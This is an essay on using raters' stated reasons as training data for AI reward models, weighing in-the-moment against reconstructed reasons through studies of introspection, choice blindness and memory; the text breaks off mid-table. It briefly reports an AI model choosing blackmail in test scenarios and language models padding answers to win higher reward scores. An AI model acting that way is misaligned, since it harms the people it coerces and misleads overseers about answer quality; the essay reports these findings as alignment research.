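# Reasons given in the moment and reasons reconstructed later as training data for AI alignment

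## Stated reasons, deciding criteria and the time at which a reason is given

Companies that build AI systems train them partly on human judgments. In a typical judgment, a person, usually called a rater, reads two answers an AI model has written to the same question and records which is better. This record is called a preference label. Some developers also ask raters why they chose the answer they did, and train on the reasons as well as the labels. A rater can give a reason while she is still deciding or after she has chosen, and the two reasons may differ. Which kind of reason makes better training data depends partly on psychology (how well people know why they chose) and partly on machine learning (how training on reasons affects a model).

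Suppose a rater compares a few hundred pairs of answers to factual questions, and in every pair she prefers the accurate answer, which is also the longer one. For the question of when the Suez Canal opened, the first answer gives 1869 and adds two sentences about the company that dug it, while the second gives only the date 1896. She prefers the first. Her labels are equally consistent with caring about accuracy and with liking long answers. Accuracy and length are confounded features here, meaning that they always occur together in the training data, so a developer cannot tell from the labels which one matters. More pairs of the same kind will not help. But if the rater writes that the second answer has the wrong date, the developer has evidence about her criterion that the labels do not contain.

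Real preference data are less tidy, but this problem is well known. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many scoring rules can explain the same preferences, no matter how much preference data one collects. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a public set of about 160,000 human comparisons to train models to score answers, and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score. Developers try to correct for length and sometimes overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests on school mathematics problems, where one can pad or compress an answer without making it less correct. An older scoring model rewarded padding, while some of the newest ones penalized it. Correcting for length also doesn't ensure accuracy. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length while training a small language model, its answers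 got shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### What decided the choice and what the rater says about it

The deciding criterion is the feature, or the weighting of features, that caused a judgment, in the sense that the judgment could have been different if the criterion had been different. Finding it in the Suez case would require changing the answers so that the short one gives the right date and the long one gives the wrong date. If the rater then switches to the short answer, accuracy decided her original choice, but if she still prefers the long one, length did.

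The stated reason is what she says or writes to explain the judgment, whether or not it names the deciding criterion. The endorsed criterion is the one she thinks, on reflection, should decide such cases.

The criterion that decides a judgment, the reason the rater states and the criterion she thinks should decide it can all differ. A rater skimming late in a shift may pick the longer of two answers to a question about a date because its length makes it look more thorough. In the comment box, she writes that the answer was more clearly worded. Asked the next day what ought to settle such a question, she says accuracy. She need not have lied. If she believed her comment about the wording, but the wording played no part in her choice, then she confabulated, meaning that she sincerely gave a reason that had nothing to do with the judgment.

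In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) collected 1,415 explanations for 122 items in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They found that annotators sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. Tan (2021) adds in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that people may label correctly without being able to explain how they did it, just as most drivers can predict that turning the key will start the car but cannot say why.

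The wording of the question also affects which reasons annotators give. A film review often mixes praise and complaint, and its overall verdict depends on which outweighs the other. Tan observes that researchers often ask annotators to mark only the words that support the label. An annotator who follows that instruction leaves out the weighing, even if she was aware of it. Her stated reason is then true but omits the deciding criterion, which was the balance between praise and complaint.

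The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a related distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, motivating reasons, which are the considerations in light of which someone acts, and explanatory reasons, which merely explain what the person did. In one of its examples, a Chancellor introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. A corrupt Chancellor may introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, though she would presumably still cite obesity in public. The deciding criterion is closest to the explanatory reason, since length can sway a rater who never considers it. The endorsed criterion is the rater's opinion about which reasons are normative, and the rater can be wrong about that.

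### When a reason is collected

A developer can collect a rater's reasons before, during or after her choice. She can read both answers and write down what bears on the choice before making it. She can talk while she compares them, which produces a think-aloud report if she only says what comes to mind and nobody asks her to explain herself. She can fill in a comment box seconds after choosing, or an auditor can send the pair back hours or months later and ask what she had in mind.

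The most important moment in this sequence is when she commits to an answer, because a consideration that occurs to her after that can explain the answer but no longer change it. A reason given in the moment is one she states before committing, and a reason reconstructed later is one she composes afterwards, whether two seconds or two months later.

The order in which people give reasons and take a position can matter even within a single session. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which 325 people wrote down their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment, and marked their positions on rating scales. Some wrote their thoughts first, and others marked their positions first. Some also expected to have to justify their views to another participant. The results supported the prediction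 that people who had already taken a position and expected to justify it would put most of their mental effort into defending it. People who had not yet taken a position, and did not know what their audience thought, reasoned more flexibly and along more dimensions. A rater whose supervisor reads the comment box is in much the same situation as the participants who had to justify a position they had already taken.

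Commitment also affects how people use new evidence, almost immediately. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, showed 30 people a series of twelve small discs and asked them to estimate the position of the source that generated them. Halfway through, participants had to say whether the source was to the left or the right. Discs shown just after this choice counted for more in the final estimate if they agreed with it than if they contradicted it, even though brain recordings showed that participants' visual system had registered the contradicting discs precisely. The bias appeared without time for memory to fade, but the task is very different from comparing two paragraphs about a canal. A weaker version of the bias also appeared when participants got an outside hint halfway through instead of making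 a choice, so commitment cannot be the whole cause.

A note "written at the time" may therefore be a reconstruction. In Wu's study, which copied the standard rating task, the justification page appeared 800 milliseconds after the rater chose and showed one answer instead of two. Every reason Wu collected was given after the choice, although a log accurate to the minute would show the reason and the label at the same time. Wu recommends considering procedures that make raters state their criteria before they choose.

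In practice, it is hard to tell whether a rater gave a reason before or after she decided. Her click records only the latest moment at which she can have decided, and she may have made up her mind on reading the first sentence. Anything she says aloud between that sentence and the click is then also a reconstruction, and an observer could not tell. Outside pressure can also shape reasons given before a decision. Tetlock and colleagues also found support for the prediction that people who know their audience's views, and have not yet committed themselves, tend to shift towards those views. A rater who knows that her employer values accuracy may talk about accuracy from the start.

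### How labels and reasons train a model

Some developers train a language model on preference labels directly, with a method called direct preference optimization. Others first train a reward model, which takes an answer and returns a single number, its score. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater chooses A is one half. If A scores 2 points higher, it is about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) for each pair, which raises the probability the model assigns to the rater's choice. The developer then uses the scores to train a language model, or to pick the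 best of several answers the language model has produced.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, not on why one should score higher. In the Suez batch, a reward model that tracks accuracy can assign every label the same probability as one that tracks length. Their scores diverge later, when a language model trained on them learns to get higher scores by padding its answers.

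The simplest way to use reasons in training is as text for the model to imitate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Anthropic's model Claude that took an unethical option, such as blackmail, in 22% of scenarios designed to elicit that behavior. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining such options reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. An AI model wrote those explanations, so the result is about the effect of training on reasons in general and doesn't show how good human reasons are.

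A developer can also train a reward model to predict the rater's reason along with the preference. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) had people compare 350 pairs of routes driven by a simulated robot. For each pair, a person picked the better route and ticked tags such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model had one output for the score and another for predicting the tags, and it was trained on the preference error plus 0.2 times the tag error. Both outputs use the same internal layer, so the tags can influence which features of a route affect the score. The Suez rater could similarly tick a box marked "accuracy".

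A third use of recorded reasons is to grade the reasons a model gives. Some reward models write an assessment before giving a verdict, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared such assessments with reasons that human experts had written about the same pairs of answers. In one pair, the user had asked for advertisements with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the answer that the expert preferred, but it praised the emojis and a heading that promised to respect the limit, and it matched none of the expert's four points. The best of the 19 models tested recovered only around 40% of the human reasons. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the product of two scores, one for the verdict and one for the reasons, so a correct verdict with no matching reason scored zero. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, use a similar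 comparison to measure how often a reward model chooses the right label but gives a rationale that does not fit the reference judgment. Both methods assume that the reference reasons are correct, so if a human reference is a reconstruction, the model is scored on how well it matches that reconstruction.

The position of a reason in a training example doesn't show when the rater gave it. *WT5?!* (2020) describes a format that puts the label before the explanation. For example, the model reads a film review and has to produce "negative", followed by the remark that the acting was terrible. Many recent reward models instead write their reasoning before they predict the label, as *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes. A developer can make a reason that the rater composed a month late look like deliberation by putting it before the label, or make a remark from the rater's actual deliberation look like an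 afterthought by putting it after the label.

### The argument for reasons given in the moment

The case for preferring early reasons as training data runs as follows.

1. Reasons reconstructed later misstate the deciding criterion more often than reasons given in the moment.
2. Asking for a reason in the moment leaves the judgment unchanged.
3. A model trained with a reason adopts the criterion that the reason names.
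4. The criterion that drove the judgment is the one the model should adopt.

Therefore, developers should train on reasons given in the moment. Each premise could be false even if the others are true, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The first premise is that people report their reasons more accurately before they commit to a choice than after. Experiments on confabulation show that people are often wrong about why they chose, but that is not enough to test this comparison. An experiment would count against the premise if the researcher controlled the deciding criterion, collected reasons both before and after commitment, and found as many errors before as after. Such a result is possible because people may have no access to what moves them, in which case asking sooner would not make their answers more accurate.

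The second premise fails if raters who must give reasons first produce different labels from raters who choose without giving reasons. Psychologists call such a change reactivity. Wang and colleagues, citing earlier work on annotation, recommend asking for reasons because it makes raters evaluate more carefully. If it does so by changing their choices, the premise is false. The skimming rater, for example, might start to check dates once she has to say something about each answer. Her reason would then accurately report a judgment she would not otherwise have made. A developer who wants better labels may welcome that change, but would learn little from her reason about what decided the labels already on file.

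A model that was given a reason naming accuracy but still followed length when the two conflicted would be evidence against the third premise. The best-known experiment supports the premise instead. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained software agents to pick out an object that differed from the others in colour, shape and texture. When a later test separated the three features, agents trained without explanations mostly went by colour. Agents that also had to predict explanations mentioning a single feature followed that feature more than 85% of the time. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, got a comparable result with language models. They trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. One set of documents cited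 affordability and the other cited American values. They then trained both copies on identical statements of the preferences, and each copy applied its own set of values to subjects unrelated to cheese.

Some older evidence points the other way. Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, reviewed attempts to use written explanations as extra targets and found that none had improved task performance. But task performance is the wrong measure for the Suez case. A model that follows length already gets every pair in the batch right, so a reason could change what the model follows without changing its accuracy there.

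The fourth premise is partly a question of values, so no experiment will settle it alone, but evidence can show how often raters, on reflection, reject the criterion that decided their choice. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race, a criterion hardly anyone would want a model to learn. The skimming rater, who chose an answer for its length, raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If she says so, a model trained on her reason learns to prefer long answers, but if she sincerely and wrongly writes that she chose the answer for its accuracy, the model learns to prefer accuracy, which is the criterion she endorses.

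## How accurate people are about why they chose

Much of the doubt about people's explanations of their own choices goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The paper collected experiments in which researchers set up an influence on people and then asked what had influenced them. People's answers were mostly wrong. In more recent studies, people who chose between homes or films many times gave much more accurate answers. In both cases people explained their choices afterward, so timing alone cannot account for the difference.

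### Stockings, detergents and a teacher's accent

In the best known of the 1977 experiments, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied it had played a part when the interviewers asked directly whether it might have. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying without success to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments. They guessed that people were passing over the first items they saw in favour of later ones.

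They also had 81 students memorize pairs of words and later asked them to name a detergent, among other things. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to say Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the words doubled how often students gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

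People sometimes reversed cause and effect. Students watched one of two interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most who saw the friendly interview found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. His coldness had evidently made his accent seem worse, but the students who disliked him said that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less.

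People also blamed things that had made no difference. When a power saw ran in the hall during a film, viewers rated the film no lower than other viewers did, but 55% of them said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they decided. They base this judgment on beliefs about causes that they share with others in their culture. For example, they would say they liked a pair of stockings for its sheerness rather than its place on the table, because position doesn't seem a plausible reason for liking stockings. On this account, the reason is right whenever the plausible cause happens to be the real one, but an outsider who knew only the situation could have given the same reason.

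Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. Five facts varied between versions of the file, such as whether she had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. For her intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. For how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Other women, who never saw the file, estimated how such facts would affect them, and they were about as accurate as the readers on intelligence (0.98) and on the other three qualities. Each of these correlations rests on only five averages, though, and averaging over readers would hide anyone who was more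 accurate than the rest about what had influenced her.

### Could the shoppers have known?

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, their own guesses about what would influence people turned out no better than the participants'. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

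An experimenter can use the word pairs to show that a cue influenced the group, but not to identify which students' explanations were wrong. If 10% of students name the expected product without the cue and 20% name it with the cue, about half of the cued students who named it would have done so anyway. For them, "my mother uses it" may be the true explanation.

A shopper also probably couldn't report that position affected her choice. Suppose she handles the stockings from left to right, comparing each pair with the best so far, and the last pair feels slightly softer because it is the one in her hand. She says she chose it for its softness, which accurately describes what she was thinking. She can't tell that position mattered, because she doesn't know what she would have chosen if the pairs had been in another order, or how other shoppers chose.

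*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a related objection. It argues that sceptics about introspection ask whether people can identify the psychological causes of a decision process, when they should ask whether people can report the process itself. It also argues that these sceptics wrongly equate introspection with reasoning and with retrospection. The shoppers spoke only after they had chosen, so if retrospection is a different ability from introspection, their mistakes are poor evidence about what they could have reported while choosing.

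Nisbett and Wilson partly concede the point about timing. They write that showing people could never report accurately would require interrupting them in the middle of the process, alerting them to attend to it and coaching them in introspection. They claim only that whatever access people have is too poor to produce accurate answers a few seconds or minutes later. So we cannot tell from the stocking study whether earlier reasons would have been more accurate. But their theory also gives no reason to expect that a shopper talking to herself while she felt the stockings would have mentioned their position.

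The objection about causes helps a defender of introspection more than it helps a developer, because a developer wants to know the deciding criterion, which is by definition a cause. If raters tend to prefer whichever answer they read last, a rater who truthfully says the last answer seemed clearer may be reporting her impression accurately. A model trained on her reason would still learn the wrong thing about why she chose that answer.

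### Comparing reported weights with choices

An experimenter who plants a single influence can find out whether people notice it, but not how well they know the rest of their reasons. A broader test is to describe every option by the same few attributes, vary them independently over many choices, and work out from the choices how much weight each attribute had. The usual model gives option A a value

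V(A) = w₁x₁(A) + w₂x₂(A) + …

where each x is the option's level on one attribute and each w is the weight the person puts on that attribute. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A chosen) = σ(β[V(A) − V(B)])

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, except that the score is now a sum over attributes the researcher chose, and β is larger for people who follow their weights more consistently.

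Suppose a rater compares several hundred pairs of answers in which a researcher has varied accuracy, length, clarity and friendliness. When two answers differ only in accuracy, she picks the accurate one 73% of the time. When they differ only in length, she picks the longer one 88% of the time. The log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are about 1 and 2, so length counts twice as much as accuracy. If she compares a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one, the log odds of her choosing the accurate answer should be 1 − 2 = −1, so she should pick it about 27% of the time. The researcher can check this prediction against her actual choices. In practice, a computer looks for the weights that best fit all her choices.

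The researcher then asks how much she cared about each attribute and correlates her answers with the fitted weights. Two reports she might give come out very differently:

| | Accuracy | Length | Clarity | Friendliness | Correlation with fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to her choices | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| She reports that length mattered most | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
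| She reports that accuracy mattered most | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.17 |

None of this would work on the Suez batch, where accuracy and length are confounded.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to three samples of 235 to 251 Americans. Each person made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. Two samples chose between hypothetical rental homes, which differed in features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

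For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half of the people choosing homes used a single attribute and only had to remember which one. Leaving out everyone who did this lowered the averages, but only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

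People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Besides going by one attribute, a person can treat all the attributes she considers as equally important, or note only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. With these shortcuts there were six possible methods, including the full weighing in the formula above, which only 40% of participants used. In the two home samples, 35% and 36% of people described their whole method correctly, as did 47% in the film sample. Guessing would be right one time in six. Many earlier researchers had assumed that everyone uses the full weighing, and Morris and colleagues think this led them to misjudge how much people know about their own choices.

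Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are often right about why they chose, but deny that they know more than an onlooker, so accurate reports alone would not refute them. Morris and colleagues therefore recruited observers. Each observer watched all the choices of one earlier participant, clicked the same options, and then tried to report that person's weights and method. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants had not. Even so, the observers' average correlation was roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers' averages. Choosers were also somewhat more likely to name the correct method.

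The choosers' advantage may not have come from introspection, since someone may have known for years that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. But they did not ask people to state their weights before the choices began, a control that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. This matters less to a developer than to a psychologist, because a correct report of a rater's criterion is equally useful however the rater came to know it.

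Decision scientists underestimated how closely reported weights would match fitted ones. Morris and colleagues described the home experiments to 147 of them, and their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three people. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The group was almost exactly right about the choice method, predicting that 36% of people would name it correctly.

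All of these accurate reports were reasons reconstructed later, by the definition used here. Participants described their weights after the last of 100 choices, and nobody had told them in advance that they would have to. However, the experimenters had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and a rater working through a queue may not pay that kind of attention. The reports also covered all 100 choices together, while a rater uses a comment box to explain one particular choice. A person can know that she generally cares most about location and still be wrong about why she took a particular flat.

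Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether reasoning ability, attention, questionnaires about self-reflection and other measures predicted who would be accurate, and none did. A developer therefore can't expect to find accurate raters by asking who is good at introspection.

### A less favourable case

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) found weaker self-knowledge when people chose schools. Participants made 14 choices among sets of three hypothetical high schools, most of them described by seven attributes such as graduation rate, crime rate or average test score. They then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Average correlations between these stated percentages and the weights fitted to their choices ranged from 0.45 to 0.54. When participants rated how important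 each attribute was to them, the averages were lower, at 0.34 to 0.40. Parents of high-school-aged children, who might have given the matter more thought, did about as well as a general sample.

These correlations are not directly comparable with those for homes and films. Morris and colleagues measured whether each person could tell which attributes had mattered more to them. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, measuring whether those who said they gave it more weight actually did. People who all correctly ranked graduation rate first could still do badly on Cash and Oppenheimer's measure if they misjudged how much more it mattered to them than the other attributes.

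Fourteen choices also give only a rough estimate of anyone's weights, so Cash and Oppenheimer simulated respondents who followed their stated weights exactly. Even their correlations averaged only 0.69 to 0.79. Real participants' correlations were clearly lower, though the comparison is somewhat harsh because the simulated respondents never made a careless choice. In 16% to 21% of the tasks, a participant's stated weights favoured a different school from her fitted weights. If a rater's self-knowledge were similar, then in about one in every five or six choices, a model that had perfectly learned what she said she cared about would pick a different option from one that had learned what moved her.

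### What delay adds

All of these people explained themselves within the same session. Nisbett and Wilson expected accuracy to decline with time, mainly because people forget what was in front of them. A rater who has forgotten that the rejected answer gave the wrong date cannot cite the error, even if it decided her choice. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people who forget would fall back on stock reasons or remember influences that were never there, but they did not test this.

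Later experimenters found that people's memories of their options tend to favour the one they chose, an effect psychologists call choice-supportive memory. In *Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000), 142 students chose between two job candidates, each with four good features, such as being quite intelligent, and four bad ones, such as being easily discouraged. Five minutes later, the students saw these features mixed with some new ones and had to say which candidate, if either, each had belonged to. They tended to attribute the good features to the candidate they had chosen. Other students did the same for blind dates and roommates, and in some of the scenarios they also attributed attractive features to their choice that neither option had.

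A rater who relies on memory could thus praise the chosen answer for a clear example that was in the rejected answer. But apart from this bias, the students' memories were fairly good. When they recognized a job candidate's feature, they assigned it to the right person 82% of the time for good features and 95% for bad ones.

Whether this bias grows with time is unclear. Mather and colleagues tested students on the same pair of roommates after 45 minutes at one university and after five minutes at another. The bias was no larger after the longer delay, though the students may have differed in other ways. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed the research in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* and found solid evidence that people assign features to the wrong option in recognition tests, but much less evidence for other distortions, such as forgetting the chosen option's faults. The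 only well-documented comparison of delays in their review found no significant difference in the bias between 30 minutes and two days. No experiment they reviewed went beyond two days, so these experiments don't cover the case of an auditor who asks for reasons after a month.

Some of the distortion may begin before people decide. Lind and colleagues describe experiments in which people choosing an apartment saw facts about the option they were leaning towards as more favorable than they were, and later remembered them that way. Reasons given in the moment would also have this bias, because the person is already misreading the evidence when she gives them.

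People's memories of a choice can depend more on what they believe they chose than on what they did choose. Henkel and Mather, in *Memory attributions for choices*, told some participants that they had picked an option they had in fact rejected. Their memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. This is close to choice blindness, in which people fail to notice such a switch and may go on to defend the option they rejected. An auditor who returns a pair to a rater with the wrong option marked as chosen could therefore collect fluent reasons for a choice the rater never made.

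An auditor can prevent some of these errors by showing the rater both answers again, so she doesn't have to remember which one contained the good example. Rereading won't restore her memory of what she noticed the first time, and she may notice things she missed then. If she has since learned which answer was correct, hindsight bias may also affect her account.

### When later reasons are accurate

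Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about why they chose something when the real influence was easy to notice and a plausible cause, and there were few other plausible causes. They found some support in older studies of clinical psychologists diagnosing patients and stockbrokers assessing shares. The weights these professionals said they gave each factor matched, at least partly, the weights fitted to their actual judgments. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to training, since someone who has learned how much each test score should count can report those weights without observing her own thinking.

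The choices of homes and films met these conditions fairly well. Every attribute was named and listed in a table, and each was a respectable reason for choosing. The experimenters had asked people to watch how they chose, and later asked about each attribute in turn. Morris and colleagues point out that people may find it harder to recognize an influence that nobody has spelled out, and that in choices involving other people they may not want to recognize or admit a bias. The school study met most of the same conditions, but its participants were less accurate, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee accuracy.

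A developer who must collect reasons after the label can copy the conditions under which people explain their choices more accurately. The developer could give raters a short list of named criteria, tell them beforehand to notice what sways them, and have them rate each criterion's influence soon after they choose, while both answers are still on the screen. Telling raters to notice what sways them might change which answers they prefer, a problem known as reactivity.

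Better questions will do little to reveal criteria that seem implausible or slightly shameful, such as an answer's length or its place on the screen. If people explain their choices by citing plausible causes, their errors will not cancel out over thousands of comments. Raters will mention accuracy too often and length too rarely, and their comments will agree because the raters share beliefs about what makes an answer good.

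## Choice blindness: explaining a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which of their shoppers had explained a choice wrongly. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden later found a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. They let a person choose between two options, secretly gave her the one she had rejected, and asked why she had chosen it. Most people gave a reason and reported nothing odd. The Lund group called this choice blindness.

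### Swapping the faces

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes the first full experiment. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look, depending on their group. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, he asked the participant to pick it up and explain why they had chosen it.

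Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographed faces and explained six of their choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had hidden a card with the other face behind each photograph. When the participant pointed to her choice, the experimenter slid the hidden card towards her and covered the original with his sleeve, so that about two seconds later she was holding the photograph of the face she had rejected.

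Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, then explained the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped pictures. Counted generously, participants had noticed at most 26% of the swaps. People with unlimited time noticed more than the others, but people who chose between very different faces noticed no more than people who chose between similar ones. When the experimenters described a swapping experiment to participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would spot such a change.

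Some participants gave explanations that must have been false, because the face they had chosen lacked the feature they named. In one of the paper's examples, a man who had picked a blonde woman said that he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations described the face the person had originally chosen. One participant, holding a picture of a solemn woman, said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Some explanations, such as a remark that the woman had a nice face, were too general to link to either picture.

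An experimenter who knows that a person's reason is wrong still doesn't know the right one. Suppose he hands the Suez rater the short answer as if she had picked it, and she says she liked its brevity. He knows that brevity did not decide her choice, because she chose the long answer, but he hasn't learned whether accuracy or length did.

### Comparing real and invented reasons

In the face experiment, judges who did not know which reasons were which rated those given for real choices and those given for swapped ones as equally emotional, detailed and confident. One would expect the two sets to differ if people knew why they made their real choices but had to invent reasons for the swapped ones.

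Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked harder for a difference. They ran a similar experiment with 80 new people and compared 228 reasons for real choices with 163 reasons for swapped ones, using more than 30 measures, including pauses, laughter, word length, verb tense and hedges such as "perhaps". The only two differences were that reasons for real choices contained slightly more nouns and slightly more positive adjectives. Both were in the longer explanations, for which the experimenter had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. With so many measures, chance alone would produce one or two such results, and neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. The measures were sensitive enough to find more than 20 significant differences between men's and women's explanations.

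So a developer probably can't find the false comments in a batch by looking for hesitation or vagueness. It is less clear what the similarity implies about how people arrive at their reasons for real choices.

### From faces to moral and political opinions

In a commentary on the 2006 analysis, the psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard objected that few people care deeply which of two strangers is more attractive. A person who is handed the wrong photo may find it easier to make up a reason than to conclude that she pointed to the wrong one. They suggested trying the method on moral decisions.

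Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested choice blindness with 160 people they met in a park. Participants marked on a nine-point scale how far they agreed with 12 statements about general moral principles or current controversies. One statement said that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden as a means of fighting crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The marks did not move, so someone who had agreed that surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked the participant to read some of the answers aloud and explain them, including two that the trick had reversed.

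Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed positions on current issues, usually saying that they must have misread the statement. But 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three judges read the transcripts without knowing the original answers, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. People were more likely to correct a reversal when they had felt strongly about the statement, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when their original mark was at the end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general corrected no more reversals than the rest.

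The Lund group next tried to change how people intended to vote. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. When they marked their voting intention again on a 100-point scale, it had moved towards that camp by an average of 15.9 points, compared with 1.7 points among people whose answers were unaltered.

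Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of these participants were open to changing sides, including 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% moved from one coalition to the other, though that is still a lot for a short conversation in which nobody argued with them.

An Argentine team could not reproduce this effect. Shortly before the second round of the 2015 presidential election, trained magicians interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires for *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017). Participants noticed 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, so choice blindness was common, but nobody who had favoured one of the candidates switched. At the Swedish rate of 10%, about five would have switched. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention,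 compared with 3.9% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

Participants in Buenos Aires mostly said that they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, or that the questions had missed what mattered to them. Argentine politics was highly polarized at the time, and its parties did not divide neatly into left and right, so answers on individual issues may have mattered less to the vote than in Sweden. People can defend an answer they did not give without changing a larger decision that the answer seems to bear on.

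### How explaining an answer changes later ones

The Swedish voters had both accepted false answers and argued for them, so either the acceptance or the arguing could have changed their voting intentions. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018).

Participants at Lund University used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local to national government. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read each proposal aloud and say whether they agreed with it and how strongly. The other half also had to explain why. Anyone who objected could change the answer. Everyone rated the same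 proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

The first experiment had 140 participants, and the second, which repeated it, had 232. In both, people corrected about half of the false answers. The table shows the approximate average shift towards the false answer for the two experiments combined, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | A few minutes later | A week later |
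|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and explained it | 30 | 20 |
| Accepted the false answer and only acknowledged it | 20 | 10 |
| Corrected the false answer | 3 to 4 | 2 |

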